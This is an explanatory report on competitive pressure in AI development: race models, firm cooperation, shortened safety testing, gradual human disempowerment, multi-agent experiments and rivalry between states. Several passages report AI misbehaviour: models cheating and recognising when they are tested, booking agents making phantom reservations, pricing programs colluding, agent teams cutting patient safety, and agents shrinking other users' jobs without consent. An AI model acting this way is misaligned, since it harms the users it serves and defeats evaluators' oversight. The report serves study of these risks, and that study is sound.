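*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how the number of firms affects a race to build AGI. Firms in the model divide scarce resources, such as researchers and chips, between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, each devotes a larger share to speed, and the resulting AI is more dangerous. Beyond a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect building AGI to leave them worse off than if nobody built it. This can be rational for each firm, because refusing to build AGI would not protect it from the harm if a rival went ahead.

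### A race with one winner

The best-known formal model of a race between AI developers comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

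Success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If another team succeeds, a losing team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, while at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum μ represents how much skill matters compared with cutting corners, so when μ is large, skimping on safety rarely changes who wins.

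In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so it gains εse/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal when s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) exceeds 1, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), which rises with the number of teams and with enmity, and falls as skill becomes more important.

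If every team knows every team's capability, the most capable team always wins, and it takes only as much care as its lead allows. Its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, the level of enmity between teams. With full enmity (e = 1) and a lead of 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% risk of disaster. With half the enmity and the same lead, its safety level rises to 0.6 and the risk falls to 40%.

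Armstrong and colleagues give a formula for each case. With μ = 2, the formulas produce the following chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | 2 teams, full enmity | 5 teams, full enmity | 2 teams, half enmity | 5 teams, half enmity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More teams and more enmity generally raise the risk in this model. Knowledge also raises it, which is more surprising, because a team that learns that it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, gains a reason to gamble. Extra competitors can make the race safer, however, when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability. With μ = 6 and half enmity, the chance of disaster is 2.1% with two teams and about 0.5% with five, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team seldom wins in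 a large field.

Later work has softened the finding about information. *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), which models races between states, finds public knowledge of capabilities less risky than private knowledge unless winning is highly decisive, because rivals compete less when they learn that they are far apart. Fudenberg and Koh also favour openness. In an extension of their model, pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until deployment, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their level of safety only once, so they can use information only to decide how much risk to take. Firms that watch each other over several years can also use it to respond when a rival speeds up, and the prospect of that response gives each firm a reason not to speed up.

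The percentages in the table are not forecasts. The model assumes a single prize and a single chance of disaster, so it suits a race to build one decisive system. Developers of modestly superhuman AI, by contrast, release one system after another, keep their customers when they come second, and can learn from accidents. The model also supports advice that does not depend on the exact numbers, which is to encourage teams to merge, build trust between them, and prefer lines of research in which cutting corners gains little.

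### What makes restraint easier

Drug companies also profit from being first, but they do not generally race to sell untested drugs. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at OpenAI, ask why AI should be different. They argue that in older industries, regulators, courts and customers make unsafe products expensive for the companies that sell them. Competition can still push safety down to a minimum, but most people accept that minimum.

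These forces are weaker in AI. Buyers cannot tell how safe a complex model is, and its developers have trouble measuring it themselves. Much of the harm may fall on people who never bought the product. A large enough disaster would cause more damage than the company could pay for, and beyond that point the threat of a lawsuit would not increase with the size of the harm.

Askell and colleagues then set out when a firm will cooperate, by which they mean keep its safety work at an acceptable level. Let p be the chance that the rival cooperates. Cooperation pays if

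p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d,

where a is the firm's payoff if both cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if it alone does not, and d if neither does. In the stag hunt above, a is 46, b is −10.6, c is 38.6 and d is 10, so a firm should be careful only if it is more than about 74% sure that its rival will be. A friendly phone call may not achieve that.

In the inequality, five things make cooperation more likely: more trust (p), a better result from joint restraint (a), a smaller loss for a firm whose rival does not return its restraint (b), a smaller reward for exploiting a careful rival (c) and a worse result from a general race (d). Changing the rewards can help far more than reassurance. If the lone fast firm in the stag hunt won the prize by 60 to 40 instead of 80 to 20, a firm would need to be only 15% sure that its rival would show restraint. Trust is therefore less necessary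 when something protects the second-placed firm, such as customers who stay loyal for a few extra months. A close race between the leaders makes trust more necessary, because a small burst of speed can change who is ahead.

Askell and colleagues point out that people also cooperate more easily when they will meet again, and that AI development may be a race to stay in front, with no finishing line. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, works out exactly when a simple threat of retaliation is enough to sustain cooperation. If firms play the prisoner's dilemma with L = 100 repeatedly, each threatening to go fast forever if the other does so once, a firm that stopped cooperating would gain 15 in that round and lose 27 in each later one. Leaving aside the chance that a catastrophe ends the game, cooperation would last as long as firms valued each round at more than about 36% of the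 one before it.

Real firms would find this harder because a rival has to notice the breach, and a company can cut its safety budget without telling anyone. Askell and colleagues also admit that no clear line separates cooperating from not cooperating. A company could break an understanding unintentionally because it failed to foresee the consequences of its small safety budget.

### The race to the top

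Competition may also improve safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which one company shows that a responsible practice is possible and market pressure makes others copy it. Such practices attracted many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic has recruited. Amodei asks each candidate who accepts to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. After a few do, Amodei writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have the same effect.

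In the worked example, this means that staff and customers reward the careful firm, so its share of the prize rises above 20 and, if they reward it enough, the prisoner's dilemma disappears. The idea is plausible for ordinary faults. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that for many types of accident, fierce competition should lead developers to invest considerably in safety, since safety is often hard to separate from product quality. A bank wants software that does not lose its customers' money, but it has much less reason to pay extra for a model that is one percentage point less likely to cause a disaster elsewhere, even if it could measure the difference.

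Anthropic's own record partly tests the idea of a race to the top. In September 2023 the company published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework that required stronger safeguards as its models became more capable. Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and that some companies later added filters to block help with biological weapons, as Anthropic had done. These events fit the idea, but Anthropic is judging its own influence, and its rivals might have acted anyway.

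The review also describes where the method failed. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act together. Instead, its models entered a "zone of ambiguity". They passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it could not prove that the risk was high either. Stronger models were available before larger studies could finish. Anthropic had introduced its existing safeguards alone and at a reasonable cost, but it thought some later ones might be impossible without collective action. On this evidence, companies copy safety measures that are cheap and visible, and coordination is hardest when precautions are expensive and nobody can yet demonstrate the danger.

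Amodei concedes that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real". He also acknowledges a drawback to the strategy of getting other companies to raise their standards. A company can influence others more when it leads, but by leading it speeds up the whole field.

### Whether AI is a race at all

In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Scott Alexander disputes the assumption that AI development is a race. He points out that pioneers of electricity, cars and computers, such as Thomas Edison, made fortunes without changing the balance of power for long, and that every developed country now has electricity. He treats nuclear weapons as an exception because a country either had them or did not, with no slightly worse version that could destroy half a city, whereas a developer two years behind in AI still has a slightly worse AI.

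Alexander accepts one exception, in which AI reaches some threshold and begins to improve itself explosively, so that a six-month lead might become overwhelming overnight. But its makers would then have no chance to correct it between one level and the next, so anyone who expects this ought to worry most about alignment. People who dismiss alignment because they see AI as an ordinary technology cannot consistently claim that coming second in the race would be a disaster.

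For modestly superhuman AI, much of this is convincing, since such AI gives nobody a decisive strategic advantage. In the worked example, a smaller advantage for the faster firm removes the prisoner's dilemma. With L = 100 and a split of 60 to 40 instead of 80 to 20, a lone fast firm gets 44 and a lone careful one 26. Each firm then does better by being careful, whether its rival is careful (47 against 44) or fast (26 against 20), even though the catastrophe is no worse than in the original example. Askell and colleagues assume at least a moderate advantage from being first, but they cite research which found that latecomers often do better, because they can copy the leader's work and learn from its mistakes.

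Alexander's history is weaker evidence about companies than about nations, however. Edison, Benz and Ford got rich, and the prospect of a fortune is reason enough for a company to hurry. The leading AI developer may also be able to use its models to build better ones, which would widen its lead. Alexander doubted that this would happen explosively fast while computing power was scarce. Anthropic has reportedly doubled its development speed in a year, which makes self-improvement harder to dismiss but is far from an overnight transformation.

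Developers who believe there is a decisive prize will race for it whether or not it exists. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests treating developers as basically rational people who believe that winning the race to AGI means deciding humanity's fate. Such a developer would put the winner's share close to 100, and would hurry even if the market later turned out to have room for five companies.

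### Testing times and safety policies in 2025 and 2026

If competition erodes safety, we would expect companies to spend less time testing when rivals are close. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that this had happened at OpenAI. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, testers had six months to examine GPT-4 but only days for the later, more capable o3. People involved said testing had become less thorough and had too few resources, and sources said OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. "This is when we should be more cautious, not less," one tester said, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

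Two models are weak evidence of a trend. Shorter testing can also be just as good if computers take over work that people used to do. But the testers complained about quality as well as time, and they blamed competition.

Complaints about rushed testing had spread by the summer of 2026. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that some testers were getting far less time before a release, in some cases days instead of weeks. They often had to share a single connection to the model and soon reached its usage limit. Rivalry between developers was only one cause. Tests had also become more expensive to run, and models had begun to cheat and to recognise when they were being tested, so the same number of days of testing revealed less.

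Testers also have little bargaining power. Companies give them access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side", the former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios. He attributed the short testing periods and limited access to this dependence. A company under pressure to release a model can therefore shorten outside testing without breaking any agreement.

Developers have not always reduced the depth of access they give outside evaluators. OpenAI says it has given them early versions of its models, versions with fewer safeguards, and in some cases a direct view of a model's written reasoning. Evaluators can learn more in a day with such access than with only the finished product, but some experiments still take weeks, such as laboratory studies of whether a model helps beginners with dangerous biology.

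Changes to company policies are better evidence about motives, because companies explain them in writing. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes a commitment to pause in Anthropic's old policy. The company dropped it in February 2026. According to Semafor, one executive told *TIME* that making unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic attributes the change to "a collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

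An appendix states what Anthropic will do in different competitive situations once its models are highly capable:

- If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development as long as necessary to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level have contained the risk, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can.
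- If a competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up, but will not necessarily delay.

These promises fit a stag hunt, in which a player will be careful if the others are. They don't cover the situation that matters most in a race, when a close rival is careless. In that situation, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause. It also warns that it will often lack enough information to tell which situation it is in.

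The policy is unusually direct evidence that competition affects what a safety-minded developer is willing to promise, but weaker evidence that competition had already made any model more dangerous. Anthropic writes that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses while others continue, "has not yet arisen". A company also has an interest in blaming its rivals for a change that suits its own business. And the new version added duties, including regular public reports on risk and, for the most capable models, outside review.

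Critics thought the damage would spread to other companies. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers considered the change a broken commitment, and asks why anyone else should make a promise that Anthropic could not keep. The race to the top depends on other companies copying a leader's example, and they can copy weaker commitments as easily as stronger ones.

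Anthropic has since shown that it can still slow down on its own. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) reports that at the end of November 2026 Anthropic postponed a training run by at least six weeks to make sure the model met its safety standards. Such a delay gives up part of a lead, but the pause Anthropic no longer promises could have lasted until the safeguards were ready, however far ahead its rivals had moved by then.

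## Pressure on users and firms to hand decisions to AI

Anthropic could postpone its own training run, but nobody similarly controls how much the rest of the economy relies on AI. That depends on millions of separate choices, most of them small and sensible, such as a law firm letting AI draft its contracts, a council using it to answer letters, or a patient asking it about a rash. Together, these choices can still leave everyone worse off, as happens with overfishing.

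### Three booking services

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical Friday evening in San Francisco in 2027. Three rival AI services book restaurant tables, and each learns to make phantom bookings because they win more seats for its users. The restaurants' AI systems respond by overbooking, and pricing software raises prices because demand looks high. Fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables and hundreds of people cannot eat out, even though each system has done what its owner asked.

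A hypothetical example shows why the services would behave like this. Suppose the city has 300 tables, and each of three services has 120 groups of diners. If every service requests one table per group, five in six requests succeed and each service seats 100 groups. But a service can also request two tables per group and cancel any spare table too late for anyone else to use it. Each of its groups then has two chances of getting a table, but the extra requests make every individual request less likely to succeed.

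| Services making double requests | Groups seated by each of them | Groups seated by each other service | Empty tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100 | 0 |
| One | 103 | 75 | 47 |
| Two | 90 | 60 | 60 |
| Three | 79 | – | 63 |

Each of the three booking services seats more groups by doubling its requests, whatever its rivals do. It seats 103 groups instead of 100 if neither rival doubles, 90 instead of 75 if one does, and 79 instead of 60 if both do. So all three double their requests, and each seats 79 groups instead of the 100 it would seat if none did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and more capable AI would not solve it, because a better service would only discover the tactic sooner. A deposit on every table would solve it, because booking unneeded tables would then cost money.

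Trivedi and colleagues argue that competition can eliminate such behaviour without a new rule when the same parties meet repeatedly, recognise one another and can punish a cheat. But AI agents often deal anonymously or through intermediaries, and an owner can retrain an agent or run it through a shell company. Trivedi and colleagues also cite research in which pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating.

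Restaurants could introduce deposits within a week, but some losses are harder to undo. In another of Trivedi and colleagues' examples, AI becomes standard in radiology. Junior doctors learn to read scans from the AI's annotations, while senior doctors get out of practice and catch fewer of the AI's mistakes. The AI then learns from the readings these doctors have confirmed. A hospital that wanted to go back to unaided reading might have few doctors who could still do it.

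### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this reasoning to society as a whole. It argues that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, the state and culture even if no AI sought power and AI improved only gradually. The argument starts with why these institutions serve people as well as they do today.

Institutions serve people's interests partly because people deliberately control them by voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think institutions' dependence on people may matter more. A government needs taxes, so it benefits from educated, productive citizens. It also needs soldiers and police officers, who can refuse an order or stand aside during a revolt. Companies need workers, who spend their wages, so companies make things that workers want. Even harmful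 ideologies have needed human followers, and those that ruined their followers tended to disappear with them.

The evidence for this includes "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens. Such governments can be less responsive to the public, and can use the money to keep the elite and the army loyal. There are exceptions, such as Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Strong institutions can apparently outlast some of the state's dependence on its citizens that helped create them.

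The next premise is that AI removes the need for people. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to work that machines could not do. AI that is better at nearly all intellectual work would leave less of that work to move to. Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of the American economy at about 60% for over a century, and consumer spending at about 70%. If AI did the work, wages would shrink, and so would people's influence as consumers unless they got money some other way. Modestly superhuman AI might do most office work without replacing nurses, builders or infantry, so a state could still need soldiers long after it no longer needed accountants.

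Firms and governments could still choose to keep people in charge, so the argument also depends on competition putting those that do at a disadvantage, as in Critch's story. This pressure can start before AI works alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will probably first have to compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but their work reflects human values less well, important work may drift away from what people want while people still do part of it.

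Competition also affects decisions about training. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to invest less in human skills once they think AI will soon replace them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 accountancy firms train juniors, who later move freely between the firms. A firm that gives the juniors' work to AI saves 10 a year, but every firm, including that one, loses 0.2 a year because there are fewer experienced accountants to hire. When all 100 firms have done this, each saves 10 and loses 20. Once more than 50 have stopped training, every firm is worse off than at the start, including those that stopped. But a firm that resumed training alone would lose another 9.8, so firms could regret the change and still be unable to reverse it separately.

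### How the effects reinforce one another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that a healthy institution can't be relied on to correct a failing one, as when a state taxes AI companies and supports people who have lost their jobs. Institutions can also influence each other for the worse. Tobacco companies spent decades using their money to shape laws and public attitudes, and AI companies similarly have reason to use their profits to oppose limits on AI, which would bring them more profit and influence. The incentives to replace people also apply to each institution separately, so a government trying to protect workers is itself under pressure to automate its offices.

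Protecting people from AI's effects in one area can leave them more vulnerable in another. If the state pays everyone an income from taxes on AI, people can still buy food, but they depend on a government that no longer depends on them. If the state regulates AI-made culture, it gains power over what citizens read and hear. Giving citizens more direct power over the state leaves it more exposed to whatever is shaping their opinions.

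Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In "relative disempowerment", people may be richer than ever but have little say over what the economy produces or the government decides. In "absolute disempowerment", they struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. The second outcome resembles the ending of Critch's story about automated companies, though Kulveit and colleagues explain more fully why the state might not step in.

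They propose human oversight of critical decisions, limits on AI ownership of property and taxes on AI revenue. But they expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps. The more money a limit costs, the stronger the incentive to get round it. They share Christiano's worry that a country that holds back alone will fall behind, so a national law may not be enough.

### Experiments with teams of agents

Researchers can test on a small scale whether AI agents that behave well alone also behave well together. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers. Every agent in a team ran on the same Claude model, and the researchers repeated the comparison with five models, usually running each arrangement about 30 times.

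In one task, the agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to no more than $1,000. Among the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27 people to meet the first target. Treating 27 and discharging the rest would cost an average of $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between the detection target and the cost limit.

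Teams usually chose less safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of cases caught by the team's software was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, the agents had to recommend news articles, and the most popular ones were mostly misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. Greater capability therefore did not reliably make teams safer or less safe, and a model's result on one task did not predict its result on the other.

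Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They had another AI model read the agents' records and note whether any agent had tested the finished software, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Teams of Mythos Preview agents did all three less often than the single agent. Developers usually want an agent to follow instructions and keep to its assigned part, but in a team this can leave nobody checking the work as a whole.

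The researchers also tried several remedies. The table gives the results for the sepsis task across the five models, in percentage points.

| Arrangement | Extra share of cases caught, compared with the ordinary team | Extra share left after allowing for testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 4 |
| Team with a group chat | 13 | 3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 6 |
| Team with a safety document | 15 | 14 |
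| Team with both a lead and a document | 32 | 12 |

The safety lead was a programmer responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any part of it. The document, which the manager wrote before dividing up the work, set out what a safe system had to do. It seems to have made agents more cautious in their own parts, but it hardly changed how often they tested the software or noticed harm. Together, the lead and the document were the most reliable remedy. The effect of the group chat was not statistically significant, and having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems.

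Diffusion of responsibility is a good explanation for the sepsis results, since most of the single agent's advantage disappears once the analysis controls for the three behaviours. But the researchers observed those behaviours and did not vary each one separately, so something else might explain part of the link. The explanation also fits the news task less well, since the behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one model.

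Srinivasan and colleagues' agents shared a goal. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that each served a different user but had to share something, such as a calendar or a budget. They compared teams of these agents with one "coordinator" agent that served everyone, across 77 scenarios and up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. The agents could send messages in some teams but not in others.

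Failures were largest when 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget that could not cover all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible result, compared with 30% for a team that could communicate and 7% for one that could not. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 32%, 12% and 2%. Larger teams often stalled, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from 4 to 16 agents. GPT and Qwen agents instead stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with this interference usually scored higher, so a better total could hide bad treatment of particular users.

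In another set of scenarios, which involved joint food orders and trips, one user made a special request, such as paying more so that others could pay less. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as a team did. The agent that completed the order had nearly always been sent the request, but it had received the message before acting in only 47–67% of cases. When the researchers reran failed cases and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 teams honoured the request 73% of the time, compared with 46% when the cases were rerun without that change.

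Separate agents sometimes did about as well as the coordinator, or better. In scenarios about urgent clinic appointments, GPT-5.6-terra teams scored 89.6% and the coordinator 89.9% when each patient gave all the facts in one call. With better instructions, Opus 5 teams successfully booked 95% of urgent patients, compared with the coordinator's 84%. In the computing scenarios, teams of four and eight beat the coordinator when they had a leader instructed to rank jobs by value. When separate agents failed, they often did nothing or acted too soon, and they had nothing to gain from either, unlike the booking services that made phantom reservations. Clear procedures can fix such failures more easily than they can fix a prisoner's dilemma.

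### From simulated teams to societies

These experiments are good evidence that testing an agent alone does not show how a group of such agents will behave, but they are much weaker evidence about society. Researchers designed the tasks to create conflict, and the agents worked for a short time without the reputations or long relationships that help real firms cooperate. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models. Diffusion of responsibility is an idea from research on human bystanders, but neither experiment included teams of people, so the results cannot show whether AI agents coordinate worse than the staff they might replace.

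The remedies also depended on someone with authority over the whole team. Paliskara and colleagues point out that a software company can appoint a safety lead, but the users of a shared workspace may have no common manager. In an economy, that role would fall to something like a regulator. The experiments do not test Kulveit and colleagues' further claims that regulators would come under the same pressures and that people would lose the power to change course. In the experiments, the researchers could stop a run at any time and rewrite the instructions.

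### Whether owners and voters keep control

Many critics accept that AI will do most of the work but deny that people will lose control as a result. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which discusses a legal form for companies run by AI agents, says that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that if people earn no wages, income will go to the owners of capital, who are people. It adds that even if AIs earned wages, more AIs could easily be made, and the competition could push their pay down to the cost of running them. It also suggests that a government could tax AI income at more than 50% and give the money to people.

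The essay still expects wealth and power to become very concentrated, leaving most people with little of either, because a small fraction of people own most capital. It disagrees with Kulveit and colleagues about whether the remaining owners and officials would lose control too. Its rough guess is that, with AI alignment solved, a scenario in which everyone loses influence is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

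*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that if people lose their leverage, legal rights can protect them only through an enforcer that cares about them or an AI with the legal constraints built in. Either way, people's safety depends on the enforcer's values. Kulveit and colleagues write that elections could continue while officials relied on AI to draft laws and interpret existing ones. They also cite the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs.

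The legal objection is strong while AI is only modestly more capable than humans, because people still staff the courts, the police and the army. It weakens as those bodies automate. The replacement of a state's soldiers and judges by AI may therefore be a better warning sign than the replacement of its office workers.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, disputes the claim that the effects reinforce one another. Jedlička writes that in Kulveit and colleagues' account, every feedback makes things worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Real societies, however, have protest movements, political conflict and people who change their behaviour because of what they expect. Fear of AI could change the course of events before AI itself does, just as a false rumour can ruin a sound bank if enough customers believe it and withdraw their money.

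Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but expect companies to use their wealth against it and governments to get better at predicting and suppressing unrest. Jedlička's criticism suggests that a smooth, unopposed decline is less likely, but opposition can also fail, or succeed in one country and drive the work to another. Predictions about public reactions to AI have a poor record. AI as Normal Technology notes that AI companions and "AI psychosis" surprised most observers, while the widely expected use of AI to manipulate elections had not happened.

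### How quickly institutions hand over decisions

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI is a "normal technology", doubt that organisations will hand over important decisions quickly. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* quotes their case at length but disputes it. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of software that predicts how people will behave or what will happen to them, for example to assess criminals or children at risk. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods. Safety was a major reason, because complex models can fail unexpectedly. Epic's sepsis tool performed well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Rules such as those for medical devices slow adoption further.

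Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but used it for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?* restates their view that a new ability has little economic effect until companies build products around it, reorganise their work and deal with regulation.

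The AI Futures Project replies that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, and that individuals can adopt AI without waiting for their institutions. In surveys it cites, 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, 79% of legal professionals had adopted AI (up from 19% a year earlier), and 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. It also thinks AI companies, governments and armed forces matter more than slow-moving hospitals.

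The two sides are partly measuring different things. A doctor who asks AI to check a treatment plan has not handed over the decision, and surveys of use do not show how often doctors overrule the AI. The figures are also from 2025 or earlier. The leading developers' heavy use of AI to write software shows that handover can be quick where tests catch errors easily. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger in medicine, where a cautious hospital does not immediately lose its patients to a reckless one. The AI Futures Project's reply works best in trading or software, where the slower firm loses business. The incentive to adopt AI would remain even if adoption were slow.

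### Whether honest advice would be enough

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* also challenges the idea that powerful people would allow their own decline if they had honest and extremely capable AI advisers. There are only dozens of leaders of the main AI companies and states, they deal with one another repeatedly, and their advisers would tell them where they were heading. The essay adds that handing decisions to well-aligned AI might be an improvement, since people are often selfish and incompetent. If AI were only partly aligned, millions of copies could work for years on improving its alignment, so it might not stay partly aligned for long.

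The essay then offers a possible answer to its own objection. In its scenario, 20 companies make advanced AI and hundreds more adapt it for sale. Customers may prefer AI that flatters them, so companies have less reason to offer models that give unwelcome warnings. People may come to believe that the loss of human influence does not matter, because that belief excuses what they are already doing. Those who still want honest advice may be too few to change the outcome. The essay describes this argument as more convincing than expected, but argues that markets probably would not suppress every warning, since a company's own staff would have strong reasons to want honest models.

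Honest advice does more to correct ignorance than to change incentives. In the accountancy example, a truthful AI would warn each firm that a shortage of experienced staff was coming, but would also tell it that the firm would still be 9.8 better off each year if it stopped training juniors. To act on the warning, the firms would need an agreement to keep training juniors and a way to notice if one of them stopped.

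## Rivalry between states

The accountancy firms could ask their government to enforce an agreement. States have no higher authority to enforce theirs, so a deal between them lasts only while each side prefers keeping it to breaking it. States also have more at stake than firms, because a state that falls behind in AI may fear for its independence, while a firm may go out of business.

### The security dilemma

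A *security dilemma* arises when the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe, so they respond in kind. Suppose a country trains an AI system to find flaws in the software that controls its power grid. The same system could find flaws in a neighbour's grid. The neighbour cannot tell which use the country intends, and the country's next government may intend something else, so the neighbour builds a similar system. The first country now faces a new threat and expands its programme. Both countries have spent money and are less safe than before, although each wanted only to defend itself.

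AI makes the dilemma worse because outsiders have trouble judging it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. A cautious government may therefore assume the worst.

A lead in AI may also grow, because AI helps to build better AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that a small American lead could compound into a much larger one, and that other governments would then fear "trampling", in which the leader uses a decisive strategic advantage to end their countries' existence as independent states.

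A modest lead that is expected to grow can be more dangerous than a large but stable one. Two countries can live for decades with a steady difference in strength, because each knows roughly what it would get by fighting. A country that expects to become much weaker has a reason to fight before that happens. This is true even if its rival's current AI could not defeat anyone, as long as the country expects that a later system could.

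### Why states fight wars they could avoid

War destroys things that both sides value. Two states that agreed on its likely result could divide what they disputed accordingly, and both would be better off. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) showed that such a deal exists under very broad conditions, and gave private information and commitment problems as the two main reasons rational leaders sometimes miss it.

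Private information matters because states have reasons to hide or exaggerate what they know. In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at about fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about Russia's forces and knew more about its own, but, as Fearon explains, Russia had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the quality of Japan's army. Russia refused to make real concessions, and Japan went to war.

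States could make similar misjudgements about AI. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* observes that satellites can reveal the size of a data centre but not which algorithms it runs or how capable the resulting AI is, especially if developers keep their best systems to themselves. A state can also lose an advantage by proving that it has one. If it demonstrated its hacking ability by revealing a flaw in a rival's network, it would help the rival to repair that flaw.

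A commitment problem can cause war even if both sides have complete information. Suppose states A and B dispute a prize worth 100, and war would cost each of them 10. A would win a war today with probability 0.7, but B is developing AI that will reduce A's chance to 0.4.

| | A's chance of winning | Value of war to A | Value of war to B | Share for A that both prefer to war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
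| Today | 0.7 | 60 | 20 | Between 60 and 80 |
| After B's AI advantage arrives | 0.4 | 30 | 50 | Between 30 and 50 |

Today, both would prefer a 65/35 split to war, since A would get 65 instead of 60 and B would get 35 instead of 20. But once B has its AI advantage, war will be worth 50 to B, so B will accept no less than 50 in peace and A will keep at most 50. A can foresee this, so it does better by fighting now for 60. B gets 20 from that war, although it would have preferred to let A keep 65. B's leaders may offer the split sincerely, but they cannot bind themselves or their successors to honour it.

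(The example assumes that whatever A receives before the shift is too small to matter.)

A prefers war now only if its chance of winning will fall by more than 20 percentage points, because the two sides' costs of war add up to 20. In this example, the chance falls by 30 points. If it fell only to 0.55, A could keep up to 65 in peace, so it would have no reason to attack. Even a balance of 95 to 5 would not cause a war in this way if both sides expected it to last.

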